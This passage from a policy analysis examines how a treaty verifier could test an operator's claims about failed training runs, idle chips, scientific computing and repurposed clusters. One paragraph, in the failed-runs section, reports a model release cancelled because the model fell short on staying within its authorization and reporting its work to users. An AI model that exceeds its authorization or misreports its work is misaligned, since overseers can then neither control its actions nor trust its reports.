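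The invented site's H100s are much better suited to this work. In tests by Konishi and colleagues, each H100 sustained 43.3 trillion double-precision operations per second on Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. The hardware therefore gives the verifier no reason to doubt the claim. If the site had B300s instead, it would need at least 31,000 of them to match 1,000 H100s on Linpack, but it has only 20,000 chips in total.

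An operator with B300s could still reasonably point out that many simulations spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory, so fast arithmetic helps them less. On HPCG, a benchmark that represents this kind of work, the same cluster reached only about 0.5 trillion operations per second for each H100. A B300's double-precision arithmetic would be fast enough for that.

The operator could also do most of a calculation in low precision and then correct the answer in higher precision. Konishi and colleagues used this method with 8-bit numbers to solve a large system of equations. The calculation ran at the equivalent of 442.5 trillion operations per second per H100, about ten times the Linpack rate, and passed the benchmark's accuracy check. They tested only one type of problem, and the shortcut may not work for other simulations.

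Software can even emulate double precision by splitting long numbers into shorter pieces. For example, a machine that could multiply only two-digit numbers could work out 1,234 × 5 by multiplying 12 and 34 by 5 separately, then adding 6,000 and 170. The extra steps take time, but they may be worthwhile on a chip whose low-precision arithmetic is thousands of times faster.

Weak double-precision hardware can make a claim implausible but can't disprove it on its own. The operator should name the method it used and run the code on a problem with a known answer, using the same type of chip. Inspectors can then compare the accuracy and running time with those of the logged jobs. If the code takes 30 times as long as the time logged, the operator probably didn't do the work it described.

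### When the science is AI

A scientific purpose doesn't rule out training. SAKURAONE ranked 49th on a 2025 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the project that Konishi and colleagues studied used it to develop medical language models, partly by further training two existing models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. An operator could accurately call this work medical research on a supercomputer, but the treaty would still count it.

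Scientific computers can also produce data for AI developers. Morrison and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 project used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data. Frontier uses different chips, so those hours aren't directly comparable with H100 hours. Under the counting rule proposed earlier, this compute would count toward the models trained on that data, wherever the operator generated the data.

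The same rule can cover a real physics simulation, such as when a developer simulates a million molecules to train a chemistry model. A treaty could exempt conventional simulations to avoid discouraging harmless science, but it should do so explicitly. Negotiators may also want to treat some scientific models more strictly than general ones, as Executive Order 14110 did by setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

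## Test the claim that a run failed

The operator says it spent 4.3 million chip-hours, a tenth of the site's total, on a training run that it later abandoned. Here the operator admits to training, which it doesn't do in the inference and scientific computing claims. The abandoned run's 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP are under the limit, but if the declared run started from its weights, the combined total is about 1.4 × 10²⁵. What happened to those weights therefore matters more than why the run ended.

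### What people mean by a failed run

When a chip, cable or program breaks, the job crashes and restarts from its latest checkpoint. The crash doesn't reduce the compute a treaty should count, because the finished model benefits from nearly all the earlier work.

A run diverges when its loss, the prediction error that training should reduce, shoots up and doesn't come back down. Sometimes values in the model turn into "NaN" (not a number), which computers return for impossible calculations. The final weights may be useless, but a checkpoint saved an hour earlier can still be good.

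Developers also stop runs that work properly but give disappointing results. These runs leave all their weights intact. A model that isn't worth releasing may still be a good starting point for the next one, or a good source of training data.

A company can even describe a finished model as a failure. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had improved in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting its work to users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The training still produced a working model, so a training limit should count all of that training.

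The verifier should ask the operator which of these it means before discussing any evidence, because each would leave different records.

### How often training fails

Crashes are routine in large runs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them and attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three problems needed significant manual work.

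*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) studied two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Infrastructure faults caused 11% of job failures, but the jobs they stopped used over 82% of the GPU time that went to failed jobs. That time includes progress developers had already saved, so not all of it was wasted. Jobs stopped by faulty links between GPUs used 800 GPUs on average. Most of the other failures came from programming mistakes that ended small jobs quickly.

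More recent reports show large runs recovering well from failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95–97% productive training time for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that Meta spent 56% of the training time for an older model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures.

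The table scales several published failure rates to the size of the invented operator's abandoned run. It includes LLM360's K2 model, from *LLM360 K2* (2025), and two older models covered by the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The Meta calculation for 2026 assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Training job | Published rate | Equivalent for 4.3 million chip-hours |
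|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (2026) | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | About 50 |
| K2, 480 GPUs | Hardware problems almost every week | About 50 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | About 85 |
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | 1–2 GPU failures per week | About 70–130 |
| ByteDance, 1,000 GPUs | 28 runs in 10 days, including deliberate restarts | About 500 |
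| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | Over 500 |

The range is too wide for a verifier to reject a claim because it reports too many interruptions, but too few would be more suspicious. In *SIGMA* (2025), a report on training with newly introduced hardware, the longest that any job on 1,440–2,048 accelerators ran before failing was 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July. If the invented operator's log shows 2,000 chips running for 90 days without an error, the log is probably incomplete.

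Divergence seems much rarer. Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 jobs in three months, and 0.3% of those incidents involved NaN values. That figure may understate divergence, because another 17% of incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data, and engineers sometimes make such changes in response to a jump in loss. During Llama 3's main training stage, Meta saw few such jumps and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

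These figures count interruptions, not abandoned projects. *Unicron* (2024) reports that 43.4% of the most resource-intensive 5% of tasks on Alibaba Cloud ended abnormally, but developers can restart such a task. A high crash rate therefore doesn't explain why the invented operator abandoned a run that would have cost $8.6 million at the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. The operator needs to explain why it didn't resume from a checkpoint.

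### What a real failure leaves behind

| Evidence | What to expect after a real failure | What it could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Error logs | Fault codes from around the time the job stopped | Whether the fault ended the project, since successful runs have faults too |
| Restarts | A chain of jobs using the same code and checkpoints | A later job that continued the run under another name |
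| Loss curve | A jump that restarts didn't fix, or slow progress | Good weights from before the jump |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights that match hashes recorded during the run | Copies stored elsewhere |
| Replaced parts | Repair orders and new serial numbers | Whether the run continued after the repair |
| Incident reports | Dated messages between engineers trying to fix the problem | A later decision to reuse the weights |
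| Changed schedule | Chips moved to other work, and later stages canceled | A new job that is really the old one |

Hardware faults are the easiest explanation to check. Nvidia's driver writes numbered error codes to the system log, and *From Detection to Recovery* used these codes as the main way to detect failures. A repair also leaves a supplier with records that the operator can't easily alter. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month at IBM, with many cases needing vendor repair. If those rates applied to eight-chip servers, the abandoned run would have had about 15–38 hardware failures.

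An operator with no error codes might blame silent data corruption, where a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six Llama 3 interruptions that Meta attributed to it, and a Google estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. But engineers can often find the cause. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. They also built a tool that repeats the same training on individual servers and compares the results. The operator should be able to name the suspect servers and let inspectors run a similar test, although faults that occur only occasionally may take a long time to reproduce.

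For a claim of divergence, the loss curve is more useful. Wan and colleagues explain that after a deliberate restart, engineers sometimes move a run back several steps to check that the new loss curve exactly matches the old one. A genuine log of such a run should contain these overlaps. The verifier can also re-run a short segment, starting just before the loss jumped. The divergence should recur if bad data or settings caused it, but not if the cause was a hardware fault and the re-run uses working chips.

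Poor results are harder to judge because developers choose their own standards. The verifier should ask for the target that staff set before the run, the test scores and the messages in which staff decided to stop. If the abandoned model scored better than the declared one did after a similar amount of training, the operator's explanation is doubtful.

Even if the evidence that a run failed is convincing, its weights may have survived. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 failure reports from a large cloud platform, found that 74.1% of failures occurred during the main training process, when there may already be progress worth saving. The K2 developers saved 360 checkpoints, and ByteDance's system can save one at every step with less than 0.9% overhead. So even if the last checkpoint was worthless, the abandoned run could have left hundreds of usable models.

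Timing can rule out some forms of reuse. If the abandoned run used 6,000 chips for the first 30 days and the declared run started on day 31, the declared run could have continued from the abandoned run's final checkpoint. If both runs lasted all 90 days, the declared run couldn't have started from that checkpoint, although the operator could still have merged the two models.

### Three ways to count an abandoned run

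A treaty could exclude failed runs, count them in full, or count them only if another model uses their weights or data. The table shows the declared model's total under each rule.

| What happened | Ignore | Count in full | Count if reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reused anything | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| The declared run continued from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
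| The declared run continued from the final checkpoint | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

Under the reuse rule, the declared run would exceed the limit if it started from any checkpoint more than about a third of the way through the abandoned run.

The FLOP figures assume that the abandoned run achieved 40% utilization. Epoch AI notes that failed jobs and debugging tend to lower utilization, so the real FLOP figures may be smaller. The operator should have to show from its records that utilization was lower.

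Existing guidance gives some support for ignoring failed runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists "discarded branches or failed experiments" among the work that developers typically exclude. It builds on the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. Its definition still counts updates that contribute to the final model's weights, so a supposedly failed run that was later continued would still count. But it recommends excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so an operator could use an abandoned model to generate training examples without counting that compute.

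A treaty that didn't count runs labeled as failures toward the limit would be easy to exploit. An operator could train a model almost to the limit, declare the run a failure and start a new one from the model's weights. However, the rule would keep honest developers from losing part of their allowance because of a faulty chip.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project used, including on discarded branches, with exceptions for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. A verifier could apply this rule without proving where any weights went, but would still have to decide which runs belonged to the same project.

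Counting all the compute toward the declared model would put an honest operator over the limit even if, in the example, it really had discarded the failed run. The rule would also discourage developers from trying risky designs and give anyone with a failed run a reason to report it as inference. A developer might keep repairing a bad model instead of starting again, since the compute already spent would count either way.

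The reuse rule is fairer because it counts what the finished model received. The European Commission's guidelines are similar, but they would leave out an abandoned model that was the parent in distillation, so the treaty would also need the stricter rule on parent models proposed earlier.

An operator could also train four models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, keep the best and call the other three failures. No weights would pass between the runs, but the operator would have used 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to find the best model. A treaty should count all the runs used to make such a selection, just as the Commission counts discarded synthetic samples.

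The best compromise is to count a large abandoned run in full at first, then subtract it if the operator shows that no other model used its weights or data and that it wasn't part of a contest. If another model later uses its weights or data, the run would be added back to the total. Requiring this proof gives operators a reason to keep good records of failed runs. Small runs, perhaps below 10²³ FLOP, could follow the ordinary rules for test runs so that verifiers don't have to examine every failed experiment.

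### Delete the weights or hold them in escrow

The operator could offer to delete the abandoned weights, but nobody can prove that it deleted every copy. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one ordinary drive. In the training setup described in the Shanghai study, the optimizer's stored values take up six times as much space as the weights. The operator could therefore delete terabytes of optimizer files in front of inspectors and keep a copy of the weights, which it could use to continue training or generate data.

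Deleting the weights would also destroy evidence the verifier needs to re-run any of the training or compare the abandoned model with later ones. A model trained further from the abandoned weights would probably remain much more similar to them than one trained from scratch.

Escrow would preserve that evidence. The verifier would first check the checkpoints' hashes against those recorded during training. The operator would then encrypt the checkpoints and leave them in storage that it and the verifier could open only together. If a later model looked suspicious, both sides could use sealed-off computers to compare it with the stored weights. The operator could also recover the weights by agreeing to add the compute used to train them to the next model's total, so an honest operator wouldn't have to destroy valuable weights.

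The operator could still have kept a secret copy, and comparing weights wouldn't reveal that a new model had trained on the old one's outputs. Better records from the chips would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, and estimates that this is one to five years away. Baker and colleagues suggest certificates that link each workload to the GPU-hours it used. If the verifier independently knew the site's total GPU-hours, the operator could account for all of them only by disclosing every certificate, including those for failed runs.

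The invented operator should put its checkpoints in escrow by default, and the verifier should keep counting the 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the declared model's total until it has checked those checkpoints. Supervised deletion may be better for a model abandoned by its developer as dangerous, since anyone who broke into the escrow could steal it. The verifier should compare that model with the declared one before deletion and keep the hashes afterwards, although these would identify only exact copies.

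## Test the claim that the chips were idle or poorly used

The operator says that 3.0 million chip-hours, or 7% of the site's total, went unused. That equals 1,400 chips sitting idle for 90 days. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure has the same idle share, but 650 of those 1,400 chips could have brought the declared run up to the limit.

"Unused" is also vague, since it could mean a chip still in its box or one that runs all day at a fraction of its speed. The verifier should ask which state the operator means, because each requires different evidence.

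| State | Evidence that fits | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Not installed | Delivery notes, warehouse inventories, serial numbers | The same serial number in a record from a working server |
| Installed without power | A full grid connection, a rack meter at zero | Spare grid capacity, or power reaching the rack |
| Powered and unassigned | A gap in the scheduler log, with rack power at its idle level | Jobs queuing for the same type of chip |
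| Assigned and waiting | A scheduled job with chip counters near zero | Sustained arithmetic or memory traffic |
| Busy at low utilization | Active counters, but little output for the time spent | A re-run that does the same work much faster |

A chip without power can't compute, so the verifier only has to confirm where it is and that nobody has connected it. If the chip has power, the verifier needs continuous records, because the chip can start work in seconds.

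Waiting time within a job should stay in that job's row of the compute balance. If the operator moves that time to the idle row, it has to subtract the same amount from the research or inference row to avoid counting those hours twice.

### Chips waiting for electricity

In the United States, some companies have bought chips faster than they can power them. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, Business Insider reported in October 2026 that Amazon's cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks through an early-delivery process, and another $3 billion a month after that. Some racks went to warehouses because certain data centers lacked the electricity to run them, and each 72-GPU rack can need 142 kW.

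Amazon defended keeping finished equipment near its destination as normal practice. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that nobody has published the number of Amazon's servers in storage. The $5 billion figure was the value of expected deliveries. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports an estimate by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, that $200–300 billion of chips across the industry could be in storage or without power, but this estimate is too rough for a verifier to rely on.

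Chips could plausibly sit idle, though. Microsoft's chief executive warned that his company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, in an interview quoted in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the AI data centers planned for 2026 would be late or canceled, mainly for lack of power and electrical equipment, according to Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*.

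The verifier can test whether a shortage of grid power kept the chips off by comparing the capacity of the site's grid connection with its measured load. Suppose the invented site's connection allows 25 MW and its load never exceeded 20 MW. The 1,400 chips would need roughly 1.5 MW, so a shortage of grid power can't explain why they were off. The operator could still blame missing cooling or network equipment, which inspectors could check on site.

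The utility's bills are better evidence than the operator's plans. The Daily Memphian's *What a year’s worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025) compared such bills with projections for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The projections put its water use at over a million gallons a day, but the 2025 peak was about 381,000. If a site has its own generators, the verifier needs fuel records too.

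### Empty racks in China

China has the best-known surplus of computing capacity, but the statistic usually cited is rack occupancy, which is weak evidence of how many chips are idle. Nationwide rack occupancy was 71.4% at the end of June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* gives the same number but calls it a "utilization rate".

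Rack occupancy normally means the share of racks that hold equipment. The 28.6% of racks that were empty held no chips, so they can't support a claim that chips stood idle. Occupied racks may hold servers that nobody uses. The national figure also covers ordinary data centers. Many older ones are physically unsuitable for AI servers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Korea Times, so they can stay empty while AI companies struggle to find space.

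Use also varies by region. Only seven provinces had occupancy above 75%, according to a Chinese government research institute's report described in 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts utilization at some western data centers at 20–30%, compared with a government target of over 60%. It doesn't explain whether utilization means the share of rack space filled or the share of computing capacity in use.

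Chinese regulators have more detailed records. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. The verifier could ask for a site's data from before the dispute, but if China were the operator, it would be supplying its own records.

### Chips that wait and chips that work slowly

A scheduler log can hide a lot of idle time, because a job may hold a chip without using it. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs at a university. They separated three conditions:

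- In deep idle, no program is loaded and the chip draws its lowest power.
- In execution-idle, a program is loaded but does almost nothing for at least five seconds.
- In active execution, the program is working.

Among jobs that lasted at least two hours, chips were active for 61% of the time that the scheduler recorded as assigned. They did almost nothing for the other 39% (24% in deep idle and 15% in execution-idle). One innocent cause was downloading a large model before starting.

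Services that answer live requests waited the most. Once a program was loaded, they spent 61% of their time in execution-idle, compared with 12–13% for training and for processing stored inputs. Lei and colleagues also replayed request patterns from commercial services and found that chips waited 14–76% of the time. This test used one model on one type of GPU, and only 24 of the 756 university chips were H100s, so the verifier shouldn't apply these percentages directly to the invented site. The results do show that an operator whose chips wait a long time isn't necessarily lying.

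Even an active chip may run far below its peak arithmetic speed. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that an internal memo put xAI's utilization at about 11% on roughly 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors also struggled to exceed 40%. Both figures are percentages of peak arithmetic speed, not of chips in use.

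If a chip is active for 61% of its assigned time and reaches 40% of its peak rate while active, its average utilization is the product of the two, 24%. An operator could correctly report this chip as 100% occupied, 61% active or 24% utilized, so a treaty should require all three figures.

### Whether the operator had a reason to leave chips idle

At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the invented operator's idle chip-hours cost about $6 million. A company with customers waiting should be able to explain why it didn't use that capacity.

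Anthropic would find it especially hard to make this claim credible. Its S-1 describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware. It also owes minimum payments under several of its largest contracts whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic had reason to emphasize demand in the S-1, which was meant to attract investors, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had already reported usage limits and outages for paying customers. The verifier should be skeptical if such a company says that thousands of working chips had no assignment for three months.

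Chips can still sit idle when compute is scarce. Amazon had some racks waiting in warehouses even as its chief executive said its capacity wouldn't meet demand in 2026, Báo Mới reports. A company short of compute can also use its chips poorly. Scarcity mainly counts against the claim that working chips had power but nobody wanted them, because even a company with too few users of its own can lease out the surplus, as xAI did by leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

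Operators of state-funded data centers have less reason to keep their chips busy. The Strategist describes Chinese local governments competing to build data centers with subsidies, partly to raise regional GDP. Some then bought chips too weak for large AI models, according to a Communist Party publication cited by The Korea Times. etnet's *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026) reports that the same publication said leading internet companies were running at full load. A claim of long-term idleness is therefore much more believable for a local government's data center than for one of those companies.

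The Chinese surplus is largely in lower-end chips, while the invented site has H100s, so a state-funded operator would need another explanation. It might say that the site is too remote to serve customers. The Strategist reports that slow connections have left western data centers with little inference work, but training usually doesn't need quick responses. A remote site could still be a good place to train a model in secret, so the verifier shouldn't relax its checks because of a plausible excuse.

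### The power check

The simplest test of idleness is whether the chips drew less power. If an idle H100 draws 600 W less than a busy one, 1,400 idle chips would draw 0.84 MW less. The 600 W figure is an assumption, and the verifier should measure the difference on the site's own servers.

The whole site draws about 20 MW by the earlier estimate, and less efficient servers and cooling could raise that to 25 MW. The idle chips would therefore change the total by only 3–4%. If 650 of them were secretly training, the difference would be 0.39 MW, or 2% at most.

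A site-level meter could measure a change that small, but the verifier couldn't tell what had caused it. If the 10,000 chips in the inference row each drew 84 W less than expected, the site's draw would also fall by 0.84 MW. Cooling adds more uncertainty. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPUs use about 40% of the electricity at the most advanced AI data centers at peak operation. At a 25 MW site with that share, everything else would draw 15 MW, and a 6% increase in that load would be enough to offset the drop from the idle chips.

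Meters on individual servers work much better. A server with eight busy chips would draw 4.8 kW more than the same server with its chips idle, which is hard to miss. The verifier must still allow for chips that draw extra power because a program is loaded, even if it is doing nothing. On one type of Nvidia GPU, the L40S, Lei and colleagues measured about 35 W in deep idle and 110 W in this loaded but inactive state, which is called execution-idle. In a controlled test, power stayed elevated even after 34 minutes of inactivity, so a reading somewhat above the lowest level does not prove hidden work.

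This check also assumes that the same chips were idle throughout. The operator could instead mean that every chip was idle 7% of the time, or about 100 minutes a day. The verifier would then have no idle rack to inspect and would have to compare thousands of short scheduler gaps with the power records.

### How utilization changes the observed total

An operator could instead say that its chips ran constantly but did far less arithmetic than the verifier assumed. The table shows how much this assumption matters for the invented site.

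| Assumed utilization | Site total (FLOP) | Left after the declared run (FLOP) | Share of site needed for the declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 47% |
| 20% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 26% |
| 30% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 13% |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 10% |

If the whole site ran at xAI's reported 11% utilization, the compute left over would fall by more than 80%, to less than one run at the threshold. But the operator can't apply that figure to the whole site, because it has said that the declared run took 13% of the chip-hours, which implies 40% utilization for that run. If only the other chips ran at 11%, they would still have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one and a half runs at the threshold.

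An operator can also easily exaggerate how low its utilization was. Suppose it says that its research jobs ran at 11% utilization when they ran at 40%. The jobs would have needed only 1.8 million of the 6.5 million chip-hours in the research row. At 40% utilization, the other 4.7 million would be enough for 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden training, over three times the amount that would bring the declared run up to the limit.

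The operator should therefore have to show that utilization was low. Inspectors can re-run some of the slow jobs on the same servers, much as they would to measure inference efficiency. If the jobs finish in a quarter of the logged time, the operator needs to account for the rest. Until then, the verifier should keep assuming high utilization.

### Seals, restart notices and a cap

It would be easier to prevent idle chips from running than to prove afterwards that they didn't run. The MIRI draft already has inspectors confirm that switched-off chips stay off when nobody can verify their work. A treaty could make this routine for any rack the operator expects to leave unused for more than a week. The operator would disconnect the power and network cables, and inspectors would put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the connectors. The verifier could then accept those chip-hours as idle without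 seeing any code or data.

Before breaking a seal, the operator would give 72 hours' notice and say what the chips would be used for. Inspectors would then have time to arrive or check a camera. A late inspection would carry little risk, because all 1,400 idle chips would need about 42 days at 40% utilization to do the missing 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In three days they could do about 7% of it.

Hot spares have to replace broken chips quickly, so they can't wait three days. The treaty could let operators leave 1% of their chips unsealed as hot spares, with a meter on each server. At the invented site, that would be 200 chips, which could do about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days if the operator misused them all. Inspectors could also ask the operator, without warning, to run a test program on a few spares. If a spare were part of a secret training run, the operator would have to interrupt that run to comply.

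The treaty should also cap idleness that the operator can't explain. It could use the simple definition in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), which counts a machine as idle when its GPU utilization stays below 5% for 30 minutes. This would exclude nearly all the pauses that Lei and colleagues found inside running jobs, 99% of which lasted under 14 minutes. Those pauses are part of the jobs, and a cap that counted them would penalize almost every operator.

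The cap on unexplained idle hours could be the earlier allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP for errors in the compute balance. For the invented site, that is about 700,000 chip-hours, or 325 chips for the whole period. Unexplained hours above the cap would count as training, at an assumed 50% utilization, until the operator produced better evidence. If the invented operator could explain none of the hours in its idle row, this would add 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the declared run and put it over the limit.

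These rules would place very little burden on a half-empty state data center, and switching racks off would lower its electricity bill. A busy commercial service would lose some flexibility because it would have to gather its idle time into whole racks. In a test on eight GPUs, Lei and colleagues concentrated customer requests on fewer chips. This cut energy use to 56% of its previous level, but the time within which 95% of requests finished rose by at least 80%. Operators should therefore be free to spread live services across more chips, as long as they log the spare capacity and meter the servers.

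The verifier can't apply the cap retroactively to the invented site because its operator had no chance to seal anything. For those 90 days, the verifier has to compare scheduler gaps with any server power readings made at the time. If only readings of the site's total power survive, the verifier can't confirm the 7% claim, though it may be true.

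## Test the claim that a cluster was repurposed

Sealing idle racks stops their chips from computing. An operator may instead say that it has converted a cluster to another use, so the cluster still works but can no longer train. Conversion means changing a cluster so that it can no longer do the job its owner built it for, or can no longer do it easily.

Suppose the invented operator also claims that the 10,000 chips in its inference row used to be its training cluster, and that it has since converted them to run only inference. If that's true, the biggest place to hide training at the site is gone, and the operator might also have fewer machines to declare under a capability-based rule. The verifier needs to know what the operator changed and how quickly it could reverse the change.

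### Four kinds of change

The times below are rough estimates, in order from the fastest change to reverse to the slowest.

| What changed | Example | Time to reverse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A training hall gets a new name in the register | None | The new name |
| Software | The operator deletes its training programs or caps network speeds in the settings | Minutes to hours | Settings, which the operator can restore after the inspectors leave |
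| Tenant | Another company leases the site | The notice period, unless both companies agree to end sooner | Contracts, payments, the tenant's own records |
| Hardware | The operator removes the fast cables and switches between groups of chips | Days if the parts are nearby, months if it has to order them | Inspections, seals, lists of parts |

A change of tenant ranks fairly high here, but it should rank lower because the new tenant can start training on its first day without anyone having to reverse the change.

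The time needed to reverse a conversion adds to the time a forbidden run would take. At 40% utilization, the 10,000 chips need about six days to do the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would bring the declared run to the limit. If the operator can undo the conversion in an hour, it could finish that work between weekly inspections. If undoing it takes two weeks, the operator needs 20 days to finish the work, plus perhaps another two weeks to restore the conversion before the next inspection. Monthly inspections would then expose the run, but only after it had finished, so they might not deter an operator that doesn't mind getting caught.

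### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a very large training site in Memphis. It put that capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The owner's announcement, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), lists H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Even if every GPU were only as fast as an H100, together they could reach the invented treaty's limit in about 32 hours.

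Neither announcement restricts what Anthropic may run. Both companies said the capacity would go to Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which suggests inference, but SpaceXAI also described the site as suited to training, fine-tuning, inference and high-performance computing. The market research firm IDC wrote in *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) that the capacity was for "training and inference workloads", though its description may not match the contract. SpaceX argued to US regulators that it didn't have to file the agreements, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Elon Musk did mention one condition in posts quoted by Willison, a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "harm[s] humanity".

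The exit terms have already changed. SpaceX's May filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), covered capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The June version added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. According to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, Musk called this a 180-day lease and said SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

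Anthropic's October filing describes a more expensive deal with a later exit. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that neither side can start the 90-day notice period until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The earliest exits therefore fall between April and June 2027. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, and up to $120.5 billion in total. A version amended on 10 November kept the same terms, and no cancellation notice had been reported a week later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

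There is good evidence that the tenant changed. SpaceX had a reason to give up the site, since Musk said it had already moved its training to Colossus II. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX's revenue is also consistent with the change. Cape Fear Advisors calculate from its third-quarter report that one unnamed customer paid about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October rates, and Bloomberg later reported that the customer was Anthropic. A verifier could likewise compare a landlord's revenue with a tenant's costs.

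None of this would support a claim that the site can no longer train. Neither announcement mentions any change to the chips or the network, and SpaceX told regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic. Still, a lease like this one should count as a transfer of duties under a treaty. The owner would keep declaring the site, the tenant would declare what it ran there, and both would have to report any notice of cancellation on the day they gave it.

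### Slow links between fast groups

A conversion is more convincing if it limits network traffic between groups of chips, as in the earlier test of inference. The fast links inside each group stay, but copies of a model in different groups can no longer combine their changes to the weights quickly enough for large-scale training. Copies that only run inference don't need to exchange anything.

MIRI calculates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes takes up 1.34 TB. If each copy sends and receives a set every ten seconds, the traffic is about 260 GB/s. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model might produce 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU, which at two bytes per token is 1.4 MB/s. Training therefore needs over 100,000 times as much traffic as serving.

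The proposed starting threshold is 1–10 Mbit/s between servers, or about 0.1–1.3 MB/s. Traffic above it would trigger an alert, but an operator could negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its inference needed one. MIRI suggests 1 MB/s for a hard cap, which would slow the traffic itself.

Two researchers supervised by MIRI tested this in 2026 on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
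|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two small language models | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

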